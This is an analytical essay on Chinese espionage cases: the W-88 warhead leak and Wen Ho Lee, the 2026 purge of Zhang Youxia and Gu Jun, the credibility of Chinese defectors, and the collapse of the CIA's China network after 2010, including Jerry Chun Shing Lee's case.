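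The papers also showed that during the 1980s Beijing had collected a large amount of classified information about American ballistic missiles and re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Pincus and Loeb (2000) reported in *Pentagon to Add 450 Experts to Protect Defense Secrets* that this included data on the heat shield. American agencies concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more missile technology than nuclear weapons secrets, which pointed to the Defense Department and its contractors as the likely source. The Pentagon started hiring 450 counter-intelligence specialists five years after officials first told it of the suspected espionage.

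### How much the stolen secrets helped China

The Cox committee, which took the most alarming view, concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every warhead then deployed on a long-range ballistic missile, and that the thefts had saved Beijing years of work. But the committee's staff heard about the W-88 only in mid-October 1998, and the committee took testimony on the losses at just two hearings before it finished in December. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* therefore describes the committee's record on nuclear secrets as much thinner than its record on satellite launches.

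The intelligence agencies were more cautious in their assessment, which the CIA director presented in April 1999. They agreed that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future nuclear weapons. They did not know whether China had blueprints or only basic design information, and they saw no modernisation of the missiles already in service. A presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman agreed with this assessment on balance, and rejected both the idea that China had learned little and the idea that it had nearly copied the W-88.

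Two physicists with experience of nuclear weapons issues were more sceptical, according to the Congressional Research Service. W. K. H. Panofsky of Stanford University wrote that the committee's allegations of theft were largely unsupported and that nobody could separate the benefit of stolen data from that of China's own research and public sources. The committee's former deputy staff director replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence, so outside critics could not test them. Danny Stillman, who had visited Chinese weapons scientists while he worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that they had made important advances on their own. The scientists told him that they had started work on miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and succeeded in a test in September 1992. They had an interest in claiming the credit, but Stillman was one of the few Americans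 who had talked to them directly.

Beijing denied the thefts on 15 July 1999. To answer the accusation of spying, it publicly acknowledged in the same statement that it had mastered the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and said it had done so through its own efforts. Beijing had kept this secret, but Washington already knew that China had tested such a bomb in 1988.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

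The Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, started looking for the source of the W-88 data by comparing a list of people who had worked on the warhead's design with a list of people who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. By spring 1995 Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos who had hosted Chinese visitors, had become a suspect. The Cox committee did not name him.

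This method could only find someone who had worked on the design. The W-88 information in the Chinese document also appeared in a classified booklet that the government kept on Navy ships and Air Force bases, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that it could have come from "thousands of places in the U.S. government". The department's intelligence chief, Notra Trulock, nevertheless used the CIA's 76-page translation to draft a call for an investigation. In 1996 the FBI opened a formal inquiry that focused on Lee.

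Lee had given the FBI some reason to be suspicious. In 1982 he had telephoned the suspect in an earlier case about neutron bomb secrets from another weapons laboratory. Loeb (2000) reported in the Washington Post that Paul Moore, an expert on Chinese counter-intelligence who had long doubted the W-88 investigation, admitted after hearing about Lee's history that Lee could hardly have done more to attract attention. Yet Lee kept working in the division that handled warhead designs and computer codes until December 1998, which is surprising if investigators really believed he was a spy.

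In December 1999 prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count, for copying computer files, and the judge apologised to him. The FBI never found evidence that he had spied for China. By the time of his plea, it had moved its investigation to the Pentagon and the missile builders because of pages that the CIA had held since before the Lee inquiry formally began. Translating them earlier might not have spared Lee altogether, but it would have given investigators a strong reason to look beyond Los Alamos.

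In 2003 the authorities arrested James Smith, a retired FBI agent who had directed the bureau's work against China in Los Angeles, and Katrina Leung, his informant and lover. Another agent had warned Smith in 1991 about her alleged contacts with the MSS. After the arrests, the bureau reviewed whether Leung had compromised its China cases, including the W-88 investigation. One of its counter-intelligence agents said there was no evidence of a breach beyond the charges. Neither Smith nor Leung was convicted of espionage.

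### The fall of Zhang Youxia and Gu Jun

Zhang Youxia was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) called him a close ally of President Xi Jinping.

On 19 January 2026, Party investigators opened an inquiry into Gu Jun, who had been general manager of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation from 2018 to 2024. Beijing announced an inquiry into Zhang on 24 January. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed people, that officials at a closed briefing had accused Zhang of passing nuclear data to the United States. According to EFE's *China acusa de sobornos al exdirector de su corporación nuclear estatal* (2026), foreign media linked the inquiry into Gu to the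 suspicions about Zhang, but no official has confirmed the leak allegation.

Beijing's public statements since then have been about money and loyalty. The Party expelled Gu on 25 July, as Global Times' *Three former senior officials expelled from CPC for serious violations* (2026) reported. The official Chinese-language notice accused him of taking huge bribes, trading power for sex, engaging in superstition and resisting the investigation.

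Zhang lost his seat on the state Central Military Commission, the government counterpart of the Party body, on 28 August. On 21 September the Politburo expelled him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that they had formed cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the Party and taken bribes for promotions. The military had already dismissed both men, and the Party sent their cases to military prosecutors. The Chinese text of the announcement lists their breaches of political, organisational, integrity, work and personal discipline but mentions no leak of secrets.

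Two days later an editorial in the PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, accused them of political and corruption problems that threatened the Party's control of the army. It did not accuse them of espionage either. On 29 October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of Zhang and 32 other officials, according to Reuters' *China's Communist Party confirms expulsion of 33 officials*.

On 17 November prosecutors announced that they had filed a bribery charge against Gu at a court in Enshi, Hubei province. Xinhua's report of the indictment mentions no other offence. By then Beijing had not announced a charge against Zhang or a trial.

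### Reasons to doubt the accusation, and reasons not to dismiss it

Neil Thomas, an analyst of Chinese elite politics, has pointed out that China monitors its senior leaders closely and divides access to its nuclear secrets. Zhang would have found it hard to contact a foreign intelligence service unnoticed, and even as a vice chairman he would have had little need for detailed technical data on warheads.

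The argument about divided access seems the stronger of the two. In 1999 the Cox committee reported that a specialised body, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, was responsible for developing, testing and producing all of China's nuclear weapons. The indictment lists Gu's posts at nuclear power, engineering and construction companies, so he was not an obvious source of warhead designs. He could still have known about other sensitive matters, such as the production of nuclear materials. The argument about monitoring is less certain, because well-connected people can sometimes get round the rules, as Yu Qiangsheng reportedly did.

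Zhang's motive is also unclear. He was in his seventies, near the top of the system, and had far more to lose than the 1995 walk-in.

On the other side, Zhang had run the army's weapons development and procurement before he became vice chairman, so he probably knew a lot about strategic weapons. The inquiries into him and Gu became public within five days of each other, which fits the reported link between them, though an ordinary bribery investigation could also have connected a general and a nuclear executive. If its top general had spied for Washington, Beijing would have good reason to hide it, because admitting it would embarrass Xi, who had kept him in office, and could show the Americans how much Chinese investigators knew.

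Official silence therefore doesn't clear Zhang. The phrase "disloyal and dishonest" is vague enough to include espionage, but the Party uses similar language for many fallen officials. Gu's indictment is better evidence against the story. If Gu had helped pass nuclear secrets, prosecutors would probably have added a secrets charge, unless they had agreed to treat him as a witness or were handling that part of the case in secret.

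### Why purge accusations are weak evidence

Whether officials made the accusation at the briefing is a separate question from whether it was true. The Journal's sources could have described the briefing accurately even if the officials who gave it were mistaken or lying. A report from a second newspaper with its own sources in the room would only help establish whether the accusation was made.

A leadership that removes a powerful general has to justify the removal to other officers, some of whom owe him their careers. A corruption charge may not persuade them, because many have taken gifts too. Treason is a more useful charge, since anyone who defends the accused risks looking like an accomplice. The accusers control the witnesses and documents, and the accused cannot answer in public. The Party expelled Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, as a "hidden traitor" in 1968 and withdrew the verdict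 in 1980.

An accusation is good evidence of a leak only if the Party would be much less likely to make it if no leak had occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that one purged general in twenty had leaked secrets, and that the Party would accuse four in five of the leakers and one in five of the others. An accusation would then raise the chance that a general had leaked from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the Party accused both groups equally often, the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

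Zhang Youxia could also have fallen in the wider disciplinary campaign even if he had never spoken to an American spy. EFE cited official figures showing that the disciplinary authorities punished 680,000 people between January and September 2026, including 105 at or above the rank of provincial governor or minister. After the purge of the generals, the Central Military Commission's active leadership consisted only of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*.

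Officials reportedly made the accusation behind closed doors, which counts slightly in its favour, because they could have put it in the newspapers if they had only wanted to damage Zhang's reputation. But they may have cared more about convincing insiders, and accusing him privately meant they did not have to make a public case. Arrests of weapons scientists for passing secrets, or an account of the leak from an American official who knew about it, would be much stronger evidence. A conviction in a closed military court would add less, because the court could keep both the charge and the evidence secret.

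## Defectors since 2000 and the problem of checking their claims

Senior Colonel Xu Junping left a Chinese military delegation in New York in December 2000 and defected to the United States. He is the highest-ranking publicly known PLA defector, but outsiders have learned almost nothing from him. Most of the officials who defected after him gave press conferences or television interviews, often while applying for asylum, but their claims are still hard to check.

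| Made public | Person and post | Destination | Main claim | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Xu Junping, head of the defence ministry's office for the Americas and Oceania | United States | None in public | Beijing acknowledged the defection |
| 2005 | Chen Yonglin, consul for political affairs in Sydney | Australia | 1,000 Chinese agents and informants in Australia; kidnappings | His post. Police found no substance in the kidnapping case he cited |
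| 2005 | Hao Fengjun, policeman | Australia | Informers abroad report on dissidents | He received a visa; no public official finding on his documents |
| 2005 | Han Guangsheng, by his own account in charge of police and labour camps in Shenyang | Canada | Supported Chen's allegations | Little in public |
| 2009 | Li Fengzhi, by his own account an MSS officer | United States | The MSS mainly protects the Party's rule | Little in public |
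| 2012 | Unnamed MSS recruit | Australia | Ordered to spy on Chinese students abroad | A tribunal believed him |
| 2019 | Wang Liqiang, self-described spy | Australia | Operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Taiwan did not charge the people he accused with spying |
| 2024 | "Eric", former secret police agent | Australia | A police unit hunts critics overseas | Journalists investigated his story; no public official finding |
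| 2026 | Ma Ruilin, Party official in Gansu province | United States | Surveillance of religious groups | CNN confirmed his identity and career, but not his claims |

### Why governments say little about the best sources

Xu had handled routine military contacts with the Americans and had studied at Harvard. Unnamed sources told American reporters that he was a walk-in. Neither government announced the defection for about three months. The news came out in March 2001, while President Bush was meeting a Chinese vice premier. NPR's *Chinese Defection* (2001) reported that the affair had not disrupted relations much. Jin Yinan, a Chinese general, later said that Xu could have described the personalities of senior commanders and how they made decisions. Jin was judging what Xu knew, so his remark does not show what Xu told the CIA.

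Xu's case also drew attention to an earlier one. The Taipei Times (2001) reported, citing an intelligence source, that a PLA lieutenant colonel had defected to Taiwan in 1999 with classified information about troop deployments on China's south-eastern coast. Taiwan's agents in China had arranged his escape, and few people outside intelligence circles had heard of it. The story rests on one anonymous source, but the information he reportedly brought had more obvious military value than anything the later public defectors offered.

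A government that receives a defector has good reasons to keep him hidden. Once Beijing knows what he took, it can change its plans and start questioning his friends. His relatives may still be in China, and so may other sources whom his information could expose. Governments therefore prefer to say nothing about any case, which Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, called a "time-worn tradition" in 2005. As a result, outsiders can learn almost nothing from official silence about whether a reported defection is real.

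### The rumour about Dong Jingwei

In June 2021 Chinese-language anti-communist media and Twitter users claimed that Dong Jingwei, a vice minister of state security, had flown from Hong Kong to the United States with his daughter in mid-February. *High-level Chinese Defection Rumored* (Brazil and Stein, 2021) reported the rumour in English on 17 June and noted that Dong would be the highest-level defector in the People's Republic's history. He had supposedly brought information about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This made the story attractive because it seemed to explain why the Biden administration had begun to take a laboratory origin of Covid-19 more seriously.

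Han Lianchao, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, added, citing an unnamed source, that Beijing's top diplomats had demanded Dong's return. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American intelligence officer, vouched for Han's integrity but called the story a rumour, of a kind that "happens all the time". Han could have been honestly repeating something false, and nobody else could question his source.

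Chinese state media then reported that Dong had spoken at an MSS seminar. They gave no location and showed no pictures, which made those who believed he had defected more suspicious. On 22 June an unnamed senior American official denied that the United States had him. Eftimiades considered the matter closed because such denials are unusual.

Dong's later career is stronger evidence against the defection story than the seminar or the American official's statement, since a believer could still argue that Beijing had invented the seminar and that the official was protecting a source. In July 2023 Beijing put Dong in charge of its national security office in Hong Kong, and the city's chief executive, John Lee, publicly welcomed him. Beijing would not have given that post to a man who had spent months talking to the CIA. In March 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on Dong over the persecution of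 exiled activists, which it would hardly have done to a prized source. It lifted them in July 2026, along with those on other officials.

The rumour had been weak from the start, since the many articles about it added no named witness or document. Some commentators suspected that Beijing had spread it to make foreign media look foolish, but they had no good evidence either.

### Chen Yonglin's thousand agents

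Chen Yonglin approached an Australian immigration office on 26 May 2005, near the end of a four-year posting at the Chinese consulate in Sydney. A staff member heard laughter on the telephone line, suspected a hoax and rang the consulate to check his identity. Chen said he had begged staff not to call, but the immigration department said he had not objected, and a Senate committee could not decide which account was correct. Parliament of Australia's *Mr Chen Yonglin's request for political asylum* (2005) called the contact unwise, since staff could have checked his identity card or their own visa database. The UN refugee agency told the committee that officials should never ask an asylum seeker's home country to verify his statements or documents. This rule protects applicants, but it also prevents officials from checking a defector's claims with the employer that holds his personnel file.

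Within a day, Downer declined to grant Chen political asylum. Parliament of Australia's *The government's response to Mr Chen's request for political asylum* (2005) records that a foreign affairs official then suggested Chen contact his consulate to say he was all right. Neither response gave any sign that the Australians considered him a valuable intelligence source. Chen applied for an ordinary protection visa on 3 June and told his story at a public rally the next day.

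His best-known claim changed as it spread. Taipei Times' *Spy network allegation 'fabricated' Beijing says* (2005) reported that he told the rally that a ring of up to 1,000 spies was operating in Australia and had kidnapped people and taken them to China. Los Angeles Times' *Defection Spotlights Chinese Way of Spying* reported that he had announced that he spent four years managing this network. His evidence to the Senate was more modest. He said he had taken the figure of "1,000 secret agents and informants" from a document, and had inferred that a network existed because Beijing sent the consulate reports about dissidents that the consulate's own staff knew nothing about. He would not have needed to infer this if he had run the network. The figure also combines professional spies with informants, some of whom may only have passed on gossip about a neighbour.

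Chen was a much better witness about his own work. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*Chinese defector details country's espionage agenda*) that consulate officials reported to him every fortnight on Falun Gong, a meditation movement that Beijing banned in 1999, and on four other groups. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that he released three consulate papers about Falun Gong after he received his visa on 8 July. The papers support his account of the surveillance but do not establish the number of agents. The consulate said he had made up the spy network to help his asylum case, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because he kept making the allegations after he had his visa.

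He also told Radio Free Asia (*Asylum-Seeking Chinese Diplomat Says He Was Told To Harass Falun Gong Followers*, 2005) that he had removed most of the names from a blacklist of 800 Falun Gong followers. This may be true, but it is convenient for someone seeking asylum, because it makes him look less guilty and gives Beijing a reason to punish him. Outsiders could check it only by comparing earlier and later versions of the list.

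Police investigated the allegation that Chinese agents had kidnapped Lan Meng to force his father home. They found Lan, interviewed him and concluded that the allegation had no substance. Parliament of Australia's *Mr Chen's claims and support for them* (2005) reports that police never interviewed Chen, and that the committee could not understand this failure. Chen suspected that agents had threatened Lan. Lan's statement is strong evidence against a kidnapping, but Chen said that Lan's father was serving a life sentence in China, and a son in that position might be careful about what he told the police.

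Hao Fengjun supported Chen's claims. He said he had handled reports from overseas informers at the 610 Office, which directs the campaign against Falun Gong. He claimed to have hundreds of documents. VOA's *Chinese Defector Presents 'New Evidence' in Australia Spy Network* described one, an intelligence report that set out Falun Gong's plans for a conference in Sydney and named the organisers. The organisers could say whether those details were right. A correct report would be good evidence of spying if the plans had been private, but a forger could have copied them from a public poster.

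### Why asylum seekers exaggerate, and how tribunals test them

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, applicants for refugee status must show a well-founded fear of persecution. An official who knew little and offended nobody may fail this test, so he has a reason to exaggerate what he knew. The convention also excludes people who have committed crimes against humanity or serious non-political crimes. A former policeman therefore has a stronger claim if he describes a cruel system but says he did little harm himself.

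Publicity can also help an applicant get protection. Hao arrived in Australia in February 2005 and applied for protection, but no government agency contacted him until he went public in June. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that he received his visa the day after he testified to a Senate inquiry. The timing may be a coincidence, but other applicants could reasonably conclude that talking to reporters would help their cases.

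Tribunals often begin with the timing of a claim, as several cases of ordinary Chinese applicants in Australia show. Australia's former Administrative Appeals Tribunal was concerned that one man had been planning his trip months before the events that he said drove him out. In a case in the Atlas of Torture, a database of human rights rulings, an earlier tribunal noted that the applicant had asked for protection only after learning that his tourist visa had been cancelled. Tribunals are also sceptical of documents because forged papers are easy to buy in China. Another case in the same database involved an undated, unsigned paper, and the Australian government argued that the applicant had to support her story with evidence that others could verify. This is hard for someone who fled, since even a genuine defector may not have had time to copy anything.

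Without documents, a tribunal has to rely mainly on whether it believes the person. *China spy reveals Beijing's tactics* (Owens 2012) described a man in his twenties whom the MSS had recruited from a police academy and sent abroad as a student, apparently to Japan. His family had to sign a contract with heavy penalties for disobedience. He said he had refused to supply information, warned a Falun Gong follower to flee and then escaped to Australia. The head of the Refugee Review Tribunal called him "a witness of truth". His story is believable partly because he didn't claim to identify spy chiefs or know of great operations. But it also makes him look good, and the tribunal withheld most of the names, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

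Intelligence services have better tests. They can ask about an office whose layout they already know, or a colleague another source has described, and repeat the question months later. They also have to consider whether Beijing sent the volunteer, because even years of public hostility to the Party don't prove that someone is genuine. ICIJ's *China uses dissidents turned spies to infiltrate overseas activist groups* includes the case of Jian Guo, a self-described dissident and assistant to a German member of the European Parliament. German prosecutors accused him of passing more than 500 documents to Chinese intelligence, and a court convicted him in 2025.

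### Wang Liqiang's spy story

Wang Liqiang made far bigger claims than the student recruit. According to Global Voices' *Chinese defectors spying allegations rock Australian politics* (2019), he told Australian journalists in November 2019 that he had infiltrated Hong Kong's democracy movement, led a "cyber army" that interfered in Taiwan's 2018 local elections, and was about to go undercover to meddle in Taiwan's presidential election. He also said he had played a part in the 2015 kidnapping of a Hong Kong bookseller. CityNews 1130's *China say self-confessed spy seeking asylum is fraudster* (2019) reported Beijing's reply that he was a convicted fraudster wanted by the Shanghai police.

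Specialists noticed problems almost at once. The South China Morning Post's *Australia probes spy plot amid claims of Beijing's political meddling in Taiwan* cited a newsletter that called his evidence "general and vague". He was very young to have worked on so many operations in several places and apparently had no military rank. He also kept getting the name of the PLA's Joint Staff Department wrong, though an officer should know the name of the department he works for. The false South Korean passport he said he had received for the Taiwan mission was shoddy, but that alone proves little because real intelligence services sometimes produce poor work.

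Investigators could test his claims about Taiwan because he had named people. He said that his former employer, the Hong Kong company China Innovation Investment, was a front for Chinese intelligence. On 24 November 2019 investigators in Taiwan arrested its chief executive, Xiang Xin, and his wife, Kung Ching, as they tried to board a flight to Hong Kong. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that prosecutors found too little evidence to indict them under the National Security Act. A court also acquitted the couple in a separate money-laundering case. By then, according to their lawyer, Taiwan had barred them from leaving for 1,390 days (Taipei Times, 2023). The prosecutors' failure to find enough evidence in almost four years weakens his claim, but it does not prove that the couple had no links to Beijing.

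Ip's *Chinese 'spy' who claimed he undermined Hong Kong protest movement facing deportation* reports that an Australian immigration tribunal also had grave doubts about Wang's story because of his fraudulent activities. Beijing's accusation of fraud therefore had some basis, though Beijing had an obvious motive to publicise it. LatestLY's *Chinese spy who exposed CCP regime on television denied asylum in Australia*, a third-hand account, adds that the tribunal accepted Wang's fear of returning to China as "well-founded" but refused him refugee status because of fraud. The two findings are compatible, because a man who goes on television to accuse Beijing of kidnapping may be in danger in China even if he was never a spy. For the same reason, a protection visa doesn't show that everything a defector said is true.

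### What Ma Ruilin and "Eric" could know

Ma Ruilin spent 24 years in the Party system and worked for the United Front Work Department, which seeks to influence and control groups outside the Party in China and abroad. CNN confirmed from documents, photographs and phone records that he had been a mid-ranking official, but said it could not independently verify his claims (Spanish version of CNN's report, WTOP News, *Un denunciante chino revela cómo su Gobierno espía a los ciudadanos*, 2026).

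Translation can make even a confirmed job title sound more senior than it was. The Spanish text seems to describe Ma as a deputy secretary of the Gansu provincial Party committee, which would put him among the province's leaders. According to the Chinese-language World Journal, he was deputy secretary of the Party committee for the department's own staff, a much more junior post. World Journal also says that he brought his wife and two children to America in February 2024, two years before the interview, while Mint, an Indian newspaper, wrote that he had left his family behind.

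Ma's most useful testimony concerns his own work. From 2016 he ran the office that organised pilgrimages to Mecca, and he designed radio-tracking wristbands for the pilgrims. He also built a database of Gansu's religious sites and their staff, and came to regret it when the authorities extended the idea nationwide. An applicant who wanted only to look innocent would probably have left these admissions out. They are also specific enough for other officials, suppliers or pilgrims to confirm.

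Some of his other claims concerned events further from his own work. He said he knew every detail of the camps in Xinjiang, a different region, and that officials from there had travelled to Rwanda to study "real genocide". CNN's checks on his career do not show how he would have known this. His statement that the United Front works inside the United States has better support. In a 2023 case over a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan, American prosecutors alleged that a United Front official had contacted one of the accused about setting it up. That defendant pleaded not guilty, but his co-defendant admitted conspiring to act as an agent of the Chinese government.

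"Eric" told Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, about an MPS unit that tracks, kidnaps and silences critics abroad. According to a Washington Times (2024) account of the programme, he had walked into the headquarters of ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, and told an official that he was a Chinese spy. His alias protects him but makes his claims harder to check, because former colleagues and targets can't say whether they knew him. Li Fengzhi used his real name, but his main point, that the MSS exists above all to keep the Party in power, was so general that a well-read outsider could have made it.

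### Rank and access

Almost all the public defectors knew how China watches and influences people. Chen handled reports on dissidents, Hao dealt with informers and Ma managed religious groups. None of them revealed a war plan or a weapon design. This is partly because surveillance needs staff in every province and in consulates abroad, while few people see strategic plans. Asylum law also encourages defectors to talk about persecution, because describing a missile would do little to show that they face danger at home.

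But the public list is a biased sample. Xu and the lieutenant colonel who fled to Taiwan had military knowledge, and both disappeared from view. Yu Qiangsheng and the missile specialist who approached the CIA in 1995 also became known mainly through officials and reporters, not through their own interviews. Foreign governments have the most reason to hide the defectors who could reveal the most about strategic secrets, so the absence of such defectors from television is weak evidence that those secrets stay in China.

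## The loss of the CIA's sources in China from 2010, and the spy cases Beijing now publishes

Foreign services hide agents in place even more carefully than defectors. Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, Chinese counter-intelligence dismantled the CIA's network in China and killed at least a dozen of its members, but the public did not learn of this until the New York Times reported it in May 2017. Protothema reprinted the report as *Killing C.I.A. informants, China crippled U.S. spying operations*. Almost everything outsiders know about the network comes from American officials who spoke anonymously. The evidence about Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whom many in the agency blamed for the losses, is better because American prosecutors had to set out their case against him in court.

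### Paying for promotions

By 2010 the CIA understood what was happening inside the Chinese government better than it had in a long time, four former officials told the New York Times. The agency had recruited people deep inside the Beijing bureaucracy, some of whom it believed were disillusioned with official corruption. The CIA also had agents in the army, the Party and the intelligence services, according to *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, a 2020 Foreign Policy article based on interviews with more than three dozen current and former American officials.

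Corruption also helped the CIA get its agents promoted. In the 2000s Chinese officials regularly had to pay bribes, known as "promotion fees", to advance. The CIA paid these fees for some of its agents, according to four current and former officials, and one former senior CIA official said they could run into millions of dollars. Some agents also had their children's fees at expensive foreign universities covered. Axios' *Xi Jinping's anti-corruption drive had a counterintelligence motive* (2020) called this a double vulnerability for Beijing, because the money bought an official's cooperation and moved him into a job with access to more information.

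This would have been much harder in the Soviet Union, where an official with unexplained money stood out. In Beijing, an official's colleagues had unexplained money too, and they distrusted anyone who refused to take part in the corruption.

### How many people China killed or jailed

The CIA began receiving less information from its sources in China at the end of 2010, and by early 2011 senior officers realised that the sources were disappearing. The CIA and the FBI set up a joint investigation, reportedly codenamed Honey Badger, and examined nearly every employee of the American embassy. Three former officials said that the Chinese shot one source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. The CIA got several others out of the country. According to Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018), the last CIA officer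 to meet sources in China gave those who remained large amounts of cash, hoping that it would help them flee.

Published figures for the losses differ, partly because they count different groups. In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources and had killed or jailed 18 to 20 in all. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) reported that officials compared this with the number of sources Moscow caught through Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied for it inside the CIA and the FBI. A year later Foreign Policy put the number executed at around 30, and some of its sources gave higher figures. That total included people in the CIA sources' "orbit", which could mean relatives or colleagues who never worked for the CIA.

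The two accounts also disagree about the survivors. The New York Times reported that some sources went to prison, while Foreign Policy's sources said that China eventually killed every agent it had detained. Both could be right if China later executed the prisoners. Later reports have mostly used "dozens" for the dead and jailed combined. The safest figure is at least a dozen killed, and the true number is probably higher. None of these outlets published a list of names, and the officials who supplied the numbers may have been repeating the same internal estimate.

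### A traitor, careless officers or a broken system

Investigators were bitterly divided over the cause. Some thought a traitor in the CIA had given the sources away. They had reason to suspect one, since the agency had already discovered Chinese operatives among its job applicants. But Mark Kelton, who ran the CIA's counter-intelligence work, at first resisted the idea. In the 1990s the FBI had wrongly suspected his close friend Brian Kelley of spying for Russia, when the spy was in fact Hanssen, and Kelton said he would not accuse anyone without ironclad evidence.

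Other investigators blamed the CIA's own carelessness. Some FBI agents became convinced that CIA officers in Beijing too often took the same routes to the same meeting places. Some officers met sources in a restaurant where Chinese agents had hidden microphones and the waiters worked for Chinese intelligence. These mistakes could have exposed some sources, but they do not easily explain the loss of so many within two years.

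The CIA's communication system better explains the scale of the losses. The agency exchanged messages with many sources through an internet-based system that it had first used in the Middle East, where fewer people were watching the network. New sources received a temporary version, in case one of them turned out to be a double agent. The CIA meant to keep this version separate from the main system, which its trusted sources used, but a technical mistake let anyone who got into the first reach the second. The FBI and the NSA confirmed the fault by testing it, according to the former officials who spoke to Foreign Policy. The officials did not know how the Chinese first got in. A double agent could have handed over his copy, police could have seized a real agent's computer, or analysts could have noticed unusual internet traffic.

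One official found it telling that the MSS was "always pulling in the right people", but this is weak evidence for the communication theory, since a traitor's list of names would have made the MSS just as accurate. The losses in Iran are more useful for telling the theories apart, because a traitor who knew only about China could not have caused them. According to Foreign Policy's later article, Iran found a flaw in the CIA's system first and probably told Beijing about it.

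John Reidy, a contractor, had identified a critical weakness in the system years before the disaster, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that collects declassified documents. Nobody acted on his report, and he lost his job in 2011 after arranging to testify to the House intelligence committee.

In 2022 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, tested part of this story independently of the American government. Starting with one website that a CIA source jailed in Iran had used to contact the agency, it searched public archives and identified 885 others that it believed, with high confidence, the CIA had used for secret communication. *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) concluded that even a "motivated amateur sleuth" could probably have mapped the network while it was online.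 This does not show how the MSS did it, but it makes the officials' account much more credible because the evidence does not come from anonymous people who might prefer to blame a machine rather than a colleague.

The communication system cannot explain every loss, because some of the people the MSS identified were not actively using it. Chinese officers may have found them by following known agents to meetings, or somebody may have named them. The joint investigation reportedly concluded that a "confluence and combination of events" had destroyed the network, which is the most plausible explanation.

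### What Jerry Lee admitted

Lee was born in Hong Kong, served in the US Army and worked as a CIA case officer from 1994 to 2007, including in China. He then moved to Hong Kong and started a tobacco company with an associate who had ties to Chinese intelligence. In April 2010 two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 in cash and promised to take care of him "for life". On 14 May he deposited cash worth about $17,500 in his bank account. The CIA's sources began to disappear around the end of that year, so the timing is consistent with Lee having exposed them.

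The FBI and the CIA lured Lee back to the United States in 2012 by suggesting that the CIA might give him a contract. That August, FBI agents secretly searched his hotel room in Honolulu and found a thumb drive, a day planner and an address book. The planner and address book held handwritten notes with the real names of CIA sources, meeting places and phone numbers, most of them from before 2004. Agents questioned him repeatedly in 2013 and let him return to Hong Kong. According to Montague (2019), in *Ex-C.I.A. Officer Sentenced to 19 Years in Chinese Espionage Conspiracy*, investigators apparently hoped to learn more about the missing informants by watching him. The FBI arrested him in 2018. Goldman, in *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested*, described him as the central figure in the hunt for a traitor.

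On 1 May 2019 Lee pleaded guilty to conspiring to deliver national defence information to a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* lists the facts behind the plea. From May 2010 into at least 2011, Chinese officers sent him requests, most of them for sensitive information about the CIA. On 26 May 2010 he wrote a document that described where the CIA would assign officers with certain experience and gave the place and time of a sensitive operation. He told the FBI that he wrote it in response to two of the requests and considered handing it over, but never did. He also lied to investigators about the document and the notebooks.

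The plea did not establish that Lee gave Beijing any secret, let alone that he caused the collapse. Both sides conceded that there was no direct evidence that he had passed on classified information. Prosecutors told the judge it was "all but certain" that he had, while his lawyer called this conjecture, according to NBC Miami's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 19 Years for Conspiring With Chinese Spies*. The prosecutors relied heavily on more than $840,000 that they said he had received for his work. His lawyers replied that the government had never proved the money came from China, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee gets 19 years in prison*. Lee seems to have offered no convincing innocent explanation for the cash. The judge, who did not believe that his dealings with Chinese intelligence were harmless, sentenced him to 19 years on 22 November 2019.

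Lee's notebooks named at least eight sources he had handled himself, though his lawyers pointed out that the CIA had not shown that any of them came to harm. The former officials who spoke to Foreign Policy argued that he could not have done all the damage, because the CIA restricts knowledge of its sources so tightly that he would not have known who they were. The notebooks show that this overstates the effect of the restrictions. A better argument for the officials' conclusion is that he left the agency in 2007, so he would have had trouble naming anyone it recruited afterwards.

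He could still have started the collapse without knowing most of the network. If he gave the MSS one current source, its officers could have seized that person's computer and used the flaw to find others. Foreign Policy's sources raised this possibility, but nobody has published proof.

### The effects in Beijing and elsewhere

The discovery that the CIA had been paying for promotions alarmed Chinese leaders, according to American officials. In late 2012 the new Party leader, Xi Jinping, announced a campaign against corruption that punished hundreds of thousands of officials. A former senior counter-intelligence official said the campaign was partly prompted by how Americans could exploit bribery. This seems plausible, but Xi had other strong reasons for it. The Party already feared that corruption could bring it down, and the campaign let him remove rivals. American officials were also guessing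 at Chinese motives, and a former spy may want to believe that his own operation changed Chinese politics.

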